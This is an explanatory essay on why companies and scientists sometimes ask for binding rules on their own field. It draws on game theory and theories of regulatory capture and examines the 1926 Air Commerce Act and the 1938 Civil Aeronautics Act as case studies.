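# When firms and scientists ask for binding rules on their own field: aviation, CFCs, recombinant DNA, chemicals and AI

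## Why a competitor would ask to be bound by rules

Companies mostly lobby against new rules on their own business, but occasionally a company, a trade association or a group of scientists asks government to impose rules on its whole field, itself included. US aviation companies did so in the 1920s and 1930s. DuPont, the chemical maker, did so over CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that destroy stratospheric ozone. Molecular biologists did so over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and US chemical makers over the national chemicals law. Since 2023, several AI developers have made similar requests.

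The firms and scientists ask for a binding rule, a requirement that applies to every competitor in its scope and carries a penalty. It is usually a statute, but it can also be a treaty obligation or a condition of public funding. Voluntary restraint can be a unilateral pause, in which one firm stops some activity while its rivals carry on. It can also be self-regulation through an industry code, which the field writes and applies to itself. The code has no legal force, so a member that finds it too expensive can walk away. Rivals can also make a private agreement, but it binds only those who sign, and it may conflict with antitrust law because an agreement to hold back a product looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply.

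A request for rules is sincere if the asker would still make it without any private advantage from them, and strategic if the asker makes it because the rules benefit the asker, whatever they do for the public. Many requests are presumably a mix of the two, and it is rarely possible to tell the motive from the wording alone.

### Two firms and a fine

Take two firms that sell the same risky product. Each can be careful, which costs time and money, or careless. A firm's profit depends on both choices:

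| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Firm is careless | 10 | 5 |

If its rival is careful, a firm earns 10 by being careless and 8 by being careful. If its rival is careless, it earns 5 by being careless and 3 by being careful. Both firms therefore choose to be careless and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not help much, because a firm that believes its rival's promise to be careful still earns more by breaking its own.

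Now suppose the government fines each careless firm 4. A firm that is careless alone keeps 6, and two careless firms keep 1 each. A firm now earns 2 more by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both firms are careful, each earns 8, and neither pays the fine. Any certain fine above 2 would have the same effect. If inspectors catch only some offenders, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 2, so a fine of 4 works only if that chance is more than half.

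Who the fine applies to matters as much as its size. If it applies to only one firm, that firm will be careful while its rival is not, and the careful firm will earn 3, less than the 5 it earned with no rule. So a firm can consistently ask government to restrain everyone while refusing to restrain itself first.

The standard illustration comes from ice hockey. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) quoted a player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to play without a helmet, that he did so because the other players did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another player, Don Awrey, announced after a colleague's head injury that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he still did not wear one.

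Schelling also extended the dilemma to many players. He asked how many of them, k, must restrain themselves together before they are better off than if nobody did. If k is smaller than the whole field, a voluntary code among some of the firms can be worth signing, though the firms that stay out do better still and the signatories will resent them. If k equals the whole field, a code with even one holdout is not worth having. Nobody can punish a careless firm if they can observe only the total effect and not what each firm does.

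### When knowing is enough

The incentives change if a firm that is careless alone earns 7 instead of 10, perhaps because customers desert it after an accident. If its rival is careful, a firm now earns 8 by being careful and 7 by being careless. If its rival is careless, it still earns more by being careless, 5 instead of 3. Each firm therefore wants to be careful provided the other is. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, called this the assurance problem. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates the version for many players, in which care is a firm's best choice only if all the others are careful. Doubt about a single competitor can therefore be enough to make the others careless.

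Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. Care earns a firm 8p + 3(1 − p) on average and carelessness earns it 7p + 5(1 − p), so care is better when p is above two-thirds. If inspections, audits or published records give each firm that much confidence in the other, no fine is needed. *Institutions and the Free Rider* (1984) treats this as a reason why people build institutions, since rules can coordinate what people expect of one another.

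A promise alone may not give a firm confidence that its rival will be careful. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game of this kind, each side wants the other to be careful whatever it plans to do itself (a careless firm earns 7 if its rival is careful and 5 if its rival is careless). Firms will therefore promise care whether or not they intend to take it, so the promise carries no information.

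Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested the argument on students in Barcelona with three games of this type, one of which had the same two-thirds threshold. When one player could send a written statement of intent before either chose an action, pairs reached the good outcome 86 percent of the time, against 19 percent without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, players sent the cooperative message 80 percent of the time but defected in 90 percent of their choices. Even in the assurance games, messages helped only when the sender wrote them before choosing an action. When the sender chose first, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no message.

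Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much less cooperation in Manchester. Both players announced their intentions at the same time, and even when both had announced the cooperative move, fewer than half of the choices that followed were cooperative. Cooperating was worthwhile only for a player at least seven-eighths confident that the other would cooperate, but this was also true in one of Charness's games, so the threshold does not explain the difference. Perhaps it matters whether one player or both make announcements. Students playing for small sums are weak evidence about companies, and the safer conclusion is that a firm in an assurance problem should want a way to check its rivals' conduct more than it wants their promises.

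Firms often say they would hold back if the others did. This is true in the game where a lone careless firm earns 7, but in the game where that firm earns 10, only a penalty would make it true.

### Rules that pay the industry

The analysis so far counts only the firms' own profits. If "careful" meant "keeps prices high" and "careless" meant "undercuts", the original table would describe two firms that would like government to punish price cutting, which would leave their customers worse off.

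The economic theory of regulation starts roughly here. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may seek from the state: direct subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitutes and complements (butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread), and help in fixing prices.

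Stigler argued that an industry asks for rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts newcomers who dilute it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps them out. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. Refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. His figures on interstate trucking support the same argument. The number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 15,900 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew enormously and thousands of applicants a year tried to enter the industry.

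On Stigler's theory, established firms ask together for rules that keep others out. They succeed because each firm gains a lot, while the cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that few people bother to notice it. Fields with few firms should do better at this, since it is easier to get a few firms to share the cost of lobbying. Stigler did not think established firms get all they want, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

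The evidence is patchier than Stigler's famous sentence suggests. He tested his account of political power on the dates at which US states began licensing eleven occupations, expecting large and urban occupations to be licensed first. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he said that the results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives that sentence as the main example. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, which distillers had not sought.

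### Rules that hurt a rival more

Barriers to entry help every firm already in a market, but a rule can also help one of those firms against another. Suppose a rule does nothing for safety and adds 1 to one firm's cost per unit and 4 to its rival's. The rival now has to charge more or sell less, so the first firm can raise its own price or pick up customers. If that is worth more to the first firm than its added cost, it profits from the rule.

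Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this happens. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals, each of which produces until the price just covers the cost of its last unit. A costly measure pays the dominant firm if it pushes up the price that firm can charge, at its existing output, by more than it pushes up the firm's own average cost. When the measure leaves customers' demand unchanged, the condition is:

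rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ rise in own average cost > 1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)

Here m is the dominant firm's market share, d measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and s measures how strongly the rivals' output responds to price. If the rule adds 4 to the rivals' cost per unit and 1 to the firm's, the left side is 4. If the firm has half the market and d equals s, the right side is 3. The price rises by about 1.33 and the firm's cost by 1, so it gains about 0.33 on every unit it sells. If the firm has three-quarters of the market, the right side is 5 and the firm no longer gains from the rule, because its rivals are too small for their higher costs to raise the price enough.

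A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money now in the hope of recovering it later, as it would in a price war, and it gains even if the rivals survive. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it. They also found that a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can increase profits across an industry, if newcomers cannot enter and customers have no alternative to the industry's products.

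Their paper is theoretical and written for antitrust lawyers. It treats government rules as one instrument among several and doesn't count how often firms do this. Its prediction still differs from Stigler's. It predicts that the firm asking for a rule will be the one that can comply most cheaply, that it will ask for a standard it already meets or soon will, and that the rest of the field will object.

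### Bootleggers and Baptists

Neither theory explains why a legislature would go along with something so plainly self-serving. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, offered an answer based partly on his own time in government. In 1976 he took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations, intending to teach regulators some economics, and found that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. His title refers to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to pass a law that also benefits the bootleggers.

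The theory predicts a coalition and where its members' interests will differ. Yandle (1999) later wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They favor a ban on Sunday sales by legal outlets but would not back a ban on Sunday drinking. In environmental law, he expected them to want stricter limits for new plants than for old ones, exemptions for existing operations, and standards that specify a technology they already own. He could not think of a firm that had lobbied for higher taxes on emissions. His main example was a 1977 US requirement that every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated the requirement, as did interests tied to high-sulfur coal.

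Yandle remarked that once people know the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. This is also a problem with the theory, because almost any popular rule makes money for somebody, so finding a firm that profits does not show that the firm's support got the rule passed. The theory also fits awkwardly when a company asks for rules on its own field, since the company may be both bootlegger and Baptist.

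A rule can bring private gain and still be a good one. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, points out that rules that improve health or safety on balance can still favor large incumbents. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the expense far better than a small innovator can.

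### What the asker might be after

A competitor may want a rule where there would otherwise be none in order to escape a dilemma, shut out newcomers or burden a rival. It may also be thinking of its customers, or expect a different rule if it doesn't ask for one.

Frightened customers may avoid a whole industry, including its careful firms, until government vouches for its safety. A rule then increases every firm's sales, and US aviation in 1926 is a case to test this against. The airlines' requests in 1938 bear on Stigler's account of firms using regulation to limit entry and control prices. DuPont made CFCs and could also hope to sell their replacements, so it is the obvious candidate for a firm seeking rules that would raise its rivals' costs. The biologists' case raises another possibility, that people who fear a law written by outsiders will ask for rules they can help write, and so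 keep most of their self-government. Chemical makers faced a growing patchwork of state laws. A company in that position may accept a stricter federal law than it would otherwise choose if that law preempts, or displaces, state law, because even a demanding national rule can look cheap compared with up to fifty different state ones.

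## Asking for safety rules to win public confidence: US aviation in 1926

A safety rule that wins back frightened customers can also reassure insurers and lenders. An insurer that cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one may refuse to cover either, and lenders are wary of a business that nobody will insure.

A firm that asks for a rule to win public confidence expects to profit from it, so the request is at least partly strategic. But the firm profits only if the public believes the product has become safer, and that belief will not last if accidents continue. The firm's interest is therefore closer to the public's than if it wanted to shut out newcomers or burden a rival. Official histories give this motive, winning public confidence, for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the US government responsible for regulating civil flying for the first time.

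### Flying without a license

Just after the First World War, the typical American aviator was a barnstormer who flew from town to town selling rides, often to people who had never seen an airplane. The federal government had no power to license him and no means of judging whether his plane was fit to fly (Johnson 2011, *Taking Off*). In 1922 an editorial writer complained that a low-flying pilot had endangered President Harding and thousands of spectators at the dedication of the Lincoln Memorial, and added that forty other nations already regulated civil flying (quoted in Old Magazine Articles).

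TIME reported accident figures for the same year from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association. Established companies, with repair shops, inspections and experienced pilots, operated half of the country's 1,200 civilian planes. "Gypsy" pilots apparently flew most of the rest. They were young men who bought obsolete government planes for a few hundred dollars and neglected repairs.

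| Operators in 1922 | Planes | Accidents | People injured | Accidents per 100 planes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established companies | about 600 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| "Gypsy" pilots | about 600 | 122 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 1,200 | 134 | 107 | 11 |

Passengers who could not tell the established companies from other operators had to judge them all by the average of 11 accidents per 100 planes, more than five times the established companies' rate. If the figures are right, those companies had a much worse reputation than they deserved.

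The Chamber was not a neutral source, because cheap surplus planes competed with the new ones that manufacturers wanted to sell. A rule grounding surplus planes would have been good for business even if it did not reassure the public. The figures also do not adjust for how far each plane flew. Barnstormers are sometimes said to have caused 66 percent of fatal accidents in 1924, but that figure is unconfirmed. Its reputed source, the *Aircraft Year Book*, is no more independent, since HathiTrust lists the Chamber as its publisher from 1922 to 1945.

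There is better evidence that careful flying was already possible. In 1925, without a licensing law, the Post Office's Air Mail Service flew about 2.5 million miles, a third of them at night, with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. An equally careful private airline would still have needed a way to prove to strangers that it was careful.

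Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists the airlines' troubles in the mid-1920s as a skeptical public, inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance, and almost no airports or airways. Public skepticism and the lack of insurance fit the confidence motive well. Lenders fit it less well, because investors were already moving into aviation before there was any safety law. The Kelly Act of 1925 had attracted them by letting the Post Office pay private companies to carry mail. Johnson notes that no airline could then make a profit from passengers alone. Airlines therefore stood to gain mostly future customers from public confidence, while they relied on the Post Office for income.

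Voluntary safety standards already existed. In December 1925 the trade weekly *Aviation*, now Aviation Week (1925), described a new Travel Air plane built to the Aeronautical Safety Code, a set of recommended practices. But barnstormers could ignore the code and fly worn-out army trainers, and their crashes made the same headlines as anyone else's. Some states had passed their own laws, and by March 1926 there was enough interest in them for Aviation Week (1926) to start printing them week by week. Downs describes the states as slow to act, though, so conflicting state rules were probably more a future worry than a burden at the time.

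### Who asked for the law

The FAA, today's federal aviation regulator, writes that President Calvin Coolidge signed the Act "at the urging of aviation industry leaders", who thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Historical Perspective* has nearly the same sentence. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission adds that many aviation leaders wanted federal regulation to give the public confidence in air safety. The FAA doesn't name any company that urged Coolidge to sign, and the similar wording suggests that the agencies are repeating one claim rather than reporting separate findings.

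Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, a career archivist, thinks this was not quite accurate. He describes an aviation lobby that could seldom agree on anything and manufacturers who were suspicious of one another.

One clear request for federal regulation came from the National Aeronautic Association, the successor to the Aero Club of America. In March 1925 its president, Godfrey Cabot, in a statement printed by Aviation Week, committed it to supporting the Winslow bill, an earlier attempt at such regulation. The association's governors included William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor who would later write much of the 1926 law. People who wanted aviation to grow were therefore pressing for regulation in an organized way, but the association did not represent every company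 that would have to obey the rules.

The trade press was much less keen. In late 1925 *Aviation* warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might seriously affect the development of commercial flying, and Cabot wrote in to ask what the magazine meant. In January the publisher returned to the subject in Aviation Week, citing a British critic who wanted his government to remove its "stranglehold restrictions".

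Aviation Week also asked pilots what they thought, and they disagreed. A flying instructor said that incompetent pilots were taking up passengers and that only licensed pilots should be allowed to. A man with nine years in commercial flying supported the Senate bill but wanted easier rules for student pilots. By the end of March the magazine had enough letters to print a final selection against regulation and, a week later, another in favor of it. Letters to a magazine with strong views of its own are a poor survey, but they show that the people who flew for a living were not united in asking for regulation.

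Part of the disagreement was probably about what kind of flying the rules were for. In December 1925 the publisher of Aviation Week divided commercial aviation into "air transport" and "aerial service" and argued that they needed different degrees of regulation. Air transport roughly meant regular lines carrying mail, goods and passengers, and aerial service meant everything else, such as joyrides, crop dusting and photography. Airlines needed customers who would come back every week, while barnstormers sold short joyrides and moved on. Some of the barnstormers' customers may have liked the danger.

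Aerial service was also doing well without any rules. The magazine's editor, Lester Gardner, collected reports from 344 pilots who together had flown 6,283,730 miles in 1925, eight times the distance flown by the British airline Imperial Airways, according to TIME's *Commercial Mileage*. Gardner concluded that Americans flew more than the rest of the world combined. But the United States lagged behind Europe in passenger and cargo traffic, the business that needed public confidence.

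Manufacturers had concerns besides safety rules, because so many of their customers were in the armed forces. The Wright company had sold hundreds of its Whirlwind engines to the Navy and only 124 to buyers outside the US government. A House committee on military aviation recommended first that the federal government stop competing with private aircraft builders (recommendations printed in U.S. Naval Institute, 1926). The President's advisers recommended steadier military orders and letting companies own the designs they produced. A manufacturer who told Washington that his industry needed help might therefore have been asking for military orders rather than safety regulation.

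### Why Congress acted in 1926

Industry pressure also doesn't explain the timing well. Congress had already failed to pass several aviation bills, and Hoover had hurt the cause by mishandling the drafting of one, which offended influential congressmen. He had more success with a joint committee of government and engineering experts, which compiled the evidence and argued that Congress should make a start, since no first law would be perfect.

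Military aviation became a political crisis in September 1925, when the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm and a Navy seaplane went missing on its way to Hawaii. General William "Billy" Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect, and Coolidge had him court-martialed. Some of Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for all aviation, civil and military. The House committee, under Representative Florian Lampert, seemed likely to back them.

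Coolidge wanted neither the department nor the expense, so he appointed his own board under Dwight Morrow, a banker at J. P. Morgan and a friend from college. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses, about half of them fliers, and reported just over a month after it first met, ahead of Lampert's committee. It recommended that civil and military aviation stay separate and that the Department of Commerce have a bureau for civil flying. Members of the aircraft industry testified, but Downs's account of the hearings gives no company's position on licensing. The industry also had supporters on the Board. Howard Coffin, one of its nine members, was deeply involved in aircraft manufacture, and Morrow was a trustee of the Guggenheim Fund, a new charity for promoting aviation.

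Coolidge then summoned the leaders of Congress and told them he wanted a law that carried out the report and went no further. Nick Komons, an FAA historian whom Downs quotes, attributed the passage of the Act in 1926 largely to Coolidge's political skills. The supporters of regulation had been asking for it for years, and if Komons is right, they succeeded when a president needed a moderate aviation bill to head off a radical one.

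Senator Hiram Bingham, a pilot and a member of the Board, introduced a short bill covering only interstate and international flying, which the Senate passed in December 1925. The House version, largely MacCracken's work, applied to all flying, including flights within a single state, and added criminal penalties. It met several objections:

- Defenders of states' rights did not want federal officials regulating flights inside a state.
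- Some congressmen thought that the bill gave the Secretary of Commerce too much power.
- Others worried about the cost of building airports.
- Some argued that the bill took away a landowner's rights to the air above his property.

The two houses asked the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the government's aviation research body, to study the hardest points. The committee compared flying to shipping, where the federal government provided lighthouses and local governments built docks, and so recommended federal airways and local airports. It also advised against federal control of flights within a state, which it considered unnecessary for promoting national and international air commerce. Downs points out that this ignored the danger of letting unregulated planes share the sky with regulated ones. The final bill required everyone to obey federal traffic rules, but only interstate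 and international operators needed federal licenses. It dropped the criminal penalties for ordinary violations. Coolidge signed it on May 20.

### What the Act required and who paid for it

The full title of the U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926) describes it as an act "to encourage and regulate" the use of aircraft in commerce. Its regulatory provisions required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, and examine pilots and mechanics. He could suspend or revoke a certificate, although the holder had a right to a public hearing. He also had to set traffic rules, including safe altitudes, and to investigate accidents and publish their causes.

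The compromise left a large gap. A plane needed registration only if it flew in interstate or foreign air commerce, and a pilot needed a certificate only to fly a registered plane. A barnstormer who crossed a state line to sell rides came under these requirements, but one who stayed in a single state and left his plane unregistered had to follow only the federal traffic rules. A law meant to restore public confidence should have dealt with the in-state barnstormer first, because his passengers had the most to fear and his crashes did the most harm to the reputation of everyone else in aviation.

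The ordinary penalty was $500, which might be more than a surplus plane was worth, and the government could seize the plane and hold it until the owner paid. Suppose a pilot saves $100 by skipping a required repair. By the same reasoning as in the two-firm game, a $500 fine deters him if his chance of being caught is more than one in five. Because the Secretary could reduce or cancel the fine, the chance would actually have to be higher.

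Established companies had reason to like these terms. The Secretary could accept airworthiness reports from a manufacturer's own qualified staff, so a company with engineers could do some of its own inspecting. Barnstormers had no engineers, and they now had to meet upkeep standards that their business depended on avoiding. The law therefore probably raised costs for the established companies' rivals, but these were the operators with the worst accident record, and a good safety law would also have raised their costs.

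The Act did little to keep out domestic competitors. Anyone who met the standards could get a certificate, and the Secretary could not grant an exclusive right to use an airway or airport. The Act did not fix fares or limit the number of airlines, though the airlines would ask Congress to do both in 1938. It did protect the industry from foreign competition. Foreign aircraft could not carry traffic between points in the United States, and a company had to be at least 51 percent American-controlled to register its planes.

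To encourage aviation, the Act authorized the Secretary to build and run civil airways, which the airlines could not afford. These were marked routes with lights, radio beacons and emergency landing fields that let pilots find their way at night or in bad weather. The Weather Bureau had to provide forecasts for them. EBSCO attributes the Act mainly to the airlines' inability to run the network that the Post Office had built. Taxpayers would pay for the airways and cities for most airports, while operators paid to keep their planes and pilots up to standard. In June 1925 Aviation Week had summed up the administration's policy as "commercial aviation must pay its own way", but a year later the government agreed to pay a large part of the cost.

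This makes the industry's support for the bill weaker evidence that it wanted regulation. An airline that thought licensing was pointless could have supported the whole bill to get the beacons.

### What changed after 1926

MacCracken became the first head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch and issued its regulations on December 31, 1926. They filled 45 pages (Parks 2011, *The first regulations*). A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying and had to pass a flight test that included figure eights and a landing within 200 feet of a line. Owners had to have a plane in use inspected every 24 hours, and more thoroughly after every 100 hours in the air. Planes flown only for pleasure needed no license.

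Enforcement began gently. Congress had ruled out penalties for the first 90 days, and the Branch extended the deadline for license applications from March 1 to May 1, 1927, as FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records. Anyone who applied in time could carry on as before until July. In April the Branch acquired only three planes for inspection work. It relied on private doctors for pilots' medical examinations, including MacCracken's father, who was appointed over his son's protests. MacCracken offered the first pilot's license to Orville Wright, who declined because he no longer flew and did not need a license to prove that he had been first.

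The Branch also investigated accidents it may have helped cause, such as a crash after one of its beacons failed. Downs traces the later creation of an independent investigating body to this conflict of interest. The conflict also matters for public confidence, since passengers have less reason to trust a report from an office that may be at fault.

The building program moved quickly. The Branch's first beacon began operating near Moline, Illinois, in December 1926. In January 1929 a beacon in Nevada lit the last dark 20 miles of the transcontinental airway. By June 1929 seven radio beacons marked continuous courses from New York to Omaha and from Key West to Havana.

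Flying increased greatly between 1925 and 1930. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *The Aircraft Year Book For 1931* (1931) put the distance flown by American planes in 1930 at 225 million miles. Gardner's 344 pilots averaged about 18,000 miles each in 1925, and about 700 more had yet to report. If those 700 flew as much as the others, the 1925 total was about 19 million miles, and mileage grew roughly twelvefold. The comparison is rough because Gardner and the Chamber may not have counted the same kinds of flying.

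Growth in mileage does not show that flying became safer. Measuring safety would require accidents per mile for the same kind of flying before and after the Act. The Chamber's figures for 1922 compare accidents with the number of planes, not miles flown. The Air Mail Service recorded miles, but its pilots worked for the government and carried mail, so its record is a weak baseline for passenger airlines. Passenger numbers would test public confidence more directly than mileage, although they too would reflect fares, new routes and faster planes.

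The Act was also one of several changes in aviation at the time. The stock of surplus military planes was running out by 1925, and lighter, more powerful air-cooled engines were coming onto the market. Mail contracts gave airlines a steady income, and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight from New York to Paris set off nationwide enthusiasm for aviation. Even without federal licensing, these changes would have increased flying, and the better planes would probably have made it safer.

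Some evidence suggests that the law changed how people talked about the danger of flying. Lindbergh's memoir, which Standard Ebooks has republished, includes a note that his adventures from the days before flying laws "in no way describe modern commercial flying conditions". A regulated industry would want its customers to hear this, but the note is not evidence that they believed it.

The National Aeronautic Association gave the Aeronautics Branch its trophy for 1928 and wrote in the citation that commercial flying could not have progressed so far without the Branch's work. The association had campaigned for federal regulation and MacCracken had been one of its governors, so the praise is not independent. The citation lists airways, landing fields, night lighting and weather services before the licensing of pilots and planes. Those services made regular night flying possible whether or not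 passengers felt any safer, and they may well explain more of the growth in commercial flying than licensing does.

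## Asking for protection from competition: US airlines in 1938

Twelve years after the federal government began licensing pilots and planes, the airlines wanted it to protect them from competition with one another. They asked for economic regulation, meaning government control over who may run an airline, which routes it may fly and what fares it may charge. Safety regulation covers whether pilots are competent and planes are sound. An economic regulator can refuse a route even to an airline that passes every safety test, because other airlines already serve that route.

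A firm can ask for both kinds of regulation at once by arguing that competition is itself dangerous. If it wants fewer rivals, it can then ask for limits on competition to protect passengers' lives, and it may sincerely believe this argument.

Airlines had at times tried to postpone government control, and had particularly wanted to avoid limits on starting new services, according to Fagg and Fishman's *Certificates of Convenience for Air Transport*. But individual airlines saw the appeal of limits once a rival appeared. When Errett Lobban Cord's Century Pacific Lines applied to Arizona for permission to carry passengers between Douglas, Tucson and Phoenix, American Airways opposed it. TIME reported two arguments from American, neither about the safety of Cord's planes: that it had pioneered the territory and that it already gave adequate service with three round trips a day.

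### From the mail scandal to a bid of zero

The airlines' troubles began with the mail contracts they depended on. Walter Folger Brown, President Hoover's Postmaster General, used the contracts to build a national network and gave most of them to three large aviation holding companies. Van der Linden (2002) argues in *Airlines and Air Mail* that Brown was already regulating the industry much as a federal board later did for four decades. In 1934 a Senate investigation under Hugo Black exposed Brown's dealings with the airlines, and President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts and told the Army to fly the mail. The Army lost twelve men in eleven weeks, by TIME's count.

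Roosevelt had to give the mail back to the airlines, but on worse terms. Congress broke up the holding companies, and the new contracts ran for only a year at a time. Authority over the airlines was also split among the Post Office, which awarded mail routes, the Interstate Commerce Commission (the railroad regulator), which reviewed the pay, and the Department of Commerce, which oversaw safety. Wallin (2023) writes in *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* that this overlap confused the airlines and caused them hardship.

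Airlines bid for new mail routes, and the lowest bid won. By 1938 some bids were at or near zero. For a new route in Texas, Braniff offered to carry the mail for about two-thousandths of a cent per mile, and lost to Eastern, which offered to carry it for nothing. Such a bid could still be profitable, because the Commission could raise the rate later. Suppose an airline bids zero and loses 5 cents a mile on the route. If the Commission later allows it 10 cents a mile for mail, it will make 5 cents a mile for as long as it holds the route.

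Passengers had reasons to worry too. In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting, and a run of fatal crashes followed in the winter of 1936–37. Federal licensing had not reassured the public, as airlines had hoped it would.

### What Gorrell asked for

The scheduled airlines had belonged to the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which manufacturers dominated. In early 1936 they all left and formed the Air Transport Association, with Colonel Edgar Gorrell, a former Army flier, as president. TIME said the association's purpose was to coordinate things like schedules, credit, advertising and buying power, but it soon came to represent the airlines in Washington.

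Some of Gorrell's requests were about safety. During an inquiry into air accidents, he called for the government to join the airlines in paying for more weather stations, beacons, research and staff, at an estimated cost of $14 million. According to TIME, TWA's president, Jack Frye, complained that the government had changed its beacons without telling the airlines. The government's own director of air commerce agreed that the beacons and lights were inadequate.

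To Congress, Gorrell made a larger request. The airlines wanted a single independent agency, lasting rights to their routes in place of short contracts, and government control over new airlines and fares. Gorrell said that investors had already lost about half of the roughly $120 million they had put into the airlines. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A safe airline needs money for maintenance, training and modern planes.
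2. If anyone may enter the business and charge any price, competition will push fares and mail pay below cost.
3. Airlines that are losing money will economize on safety, and their crashes will frighten passengers away from every airline.
4. Investors will not pay for new planes if an airline can lose its routes at any moment.
5. The government should therefore decide who may fly each route and control what they charge.

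The claim that safety costs money is hard to dispute. But a government worried about poor maintenance can inspect it directly and ground any airline that fails, rich or poor, without penalizing careful newcomers. Gorrell's best reply would have been that inspectors were few and missed a lot, so checking an airline's finances was a useful second safeguard. That is a reasonable argument for checking an applicant's finances, but a well-financed applicant would pass and still compete with Gorrell's members.

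The claim that open competition had driven prices below cost is weaker. The worst bids came from Braniff and Eastern, two established airlines, in an auction that the government had designed badly. Some of the industry's losses came from the cancellations of 1934. Van der Linden sees some truth in the usual story that unrestricted competition ravaged a young industry, but he thinks the evidence better supports the opposite view, because the government had fostered and steered the airlines from the start.

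Gorrell's argument about investors was stronger. A plane lasts for years, so buying one to serve a one-year contract is risky. But longer contracts would have given investors the assurance they needed that the government would not take the route away, without barring other airlines from flying it.

Much of the resistance in Washington was over who would be in charge. According to Harris's *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, Roosevelt opposed a new authority until 1937 and endorsed one only in January 1938. Wallin writes that the airlines, not the government, initiated the law, which he considers unique. This probably gives them too much credit, since TIME reported that a commission Roosevelt appointed after the mail fiasco was holding hearings on a national aviation policy as early as 1934. No one disputes, though, that the airlines wanted the law. The pilots' union also stood to gain, because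 a 1934 federal ruling had given its members a pay formula that, according to Cohen's *David L. Behncke, The Airline Pilots, and the New Deal* (2000), guaranteed them "a major share in productivity gains".

### What Congress gave them

Roosevelt signed the *Civil Aeronautics Act* on June 23, 1938. It created a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. Many of the act's provisions came almost word for word from the law that regulated the railroads.

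No airline could carry passengers, goods or mail between states without a certificate for the route. To get one, a newcomer had to prove that it was "fit, willing, and able" to do the job properly and that the service was "required by the public convenience and necessity". The Authority had to reject any applicant that failed either test. Only the fitness test could relate to safety. A newcomer with excellent pilots, new planes and plenty of money could still fail on necessity. Any interested person, including the airline already flying the route, could file a protest.

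Existing airlines could get certificates much more easily. An airline that had operated continuously since May 14, 1938, less than six weeks before the signing, was entitled to a certificate for its routes "upon proof of such fact only", unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. It did not have to show that the public needed the service. The certificate had no expiry date, and the Authority could revoke it only if the airline deliberately broke the rules and continued after an order to stop. The Act also directed the Authority to issue certificates for a list of newly advertised mail routes, including one linking Brownsville, Houston and San Antonio, so a low bid for a mail route could now lead to a nearly permanent right to fly it.

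Airlines had to publish their fares, charge exactly those fares, and give thirty days' notice of any change. The Authority could suspend a fare or set one itself. Giving a passenger a secret discount became a crime. Every airline also had to follow the 1934 ruling on pilots' pay, which stopped newcomers from undercutting the others by paying their pilots less.

Control over entry and help in fixing prices were both on Stigler's list. But the airlines could not abandon a route without permission, and the Act required the Authority to allow competition "to the extent necessary" for the sound development of air transport, though the Authority decided how much was necessary.

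For safety, the Act kept the licensing of pilots and planes and added a separate safety certificate for airlines. It also set up a three-member Air Safety Board, including one airline pilot, to investigate accidents, as TIME reported. The board's independence removed the old conflict of interest in accident investigations, but Roosevelt abolished it after only two years, in the reorganization of 1940, and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board.

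### Who got in

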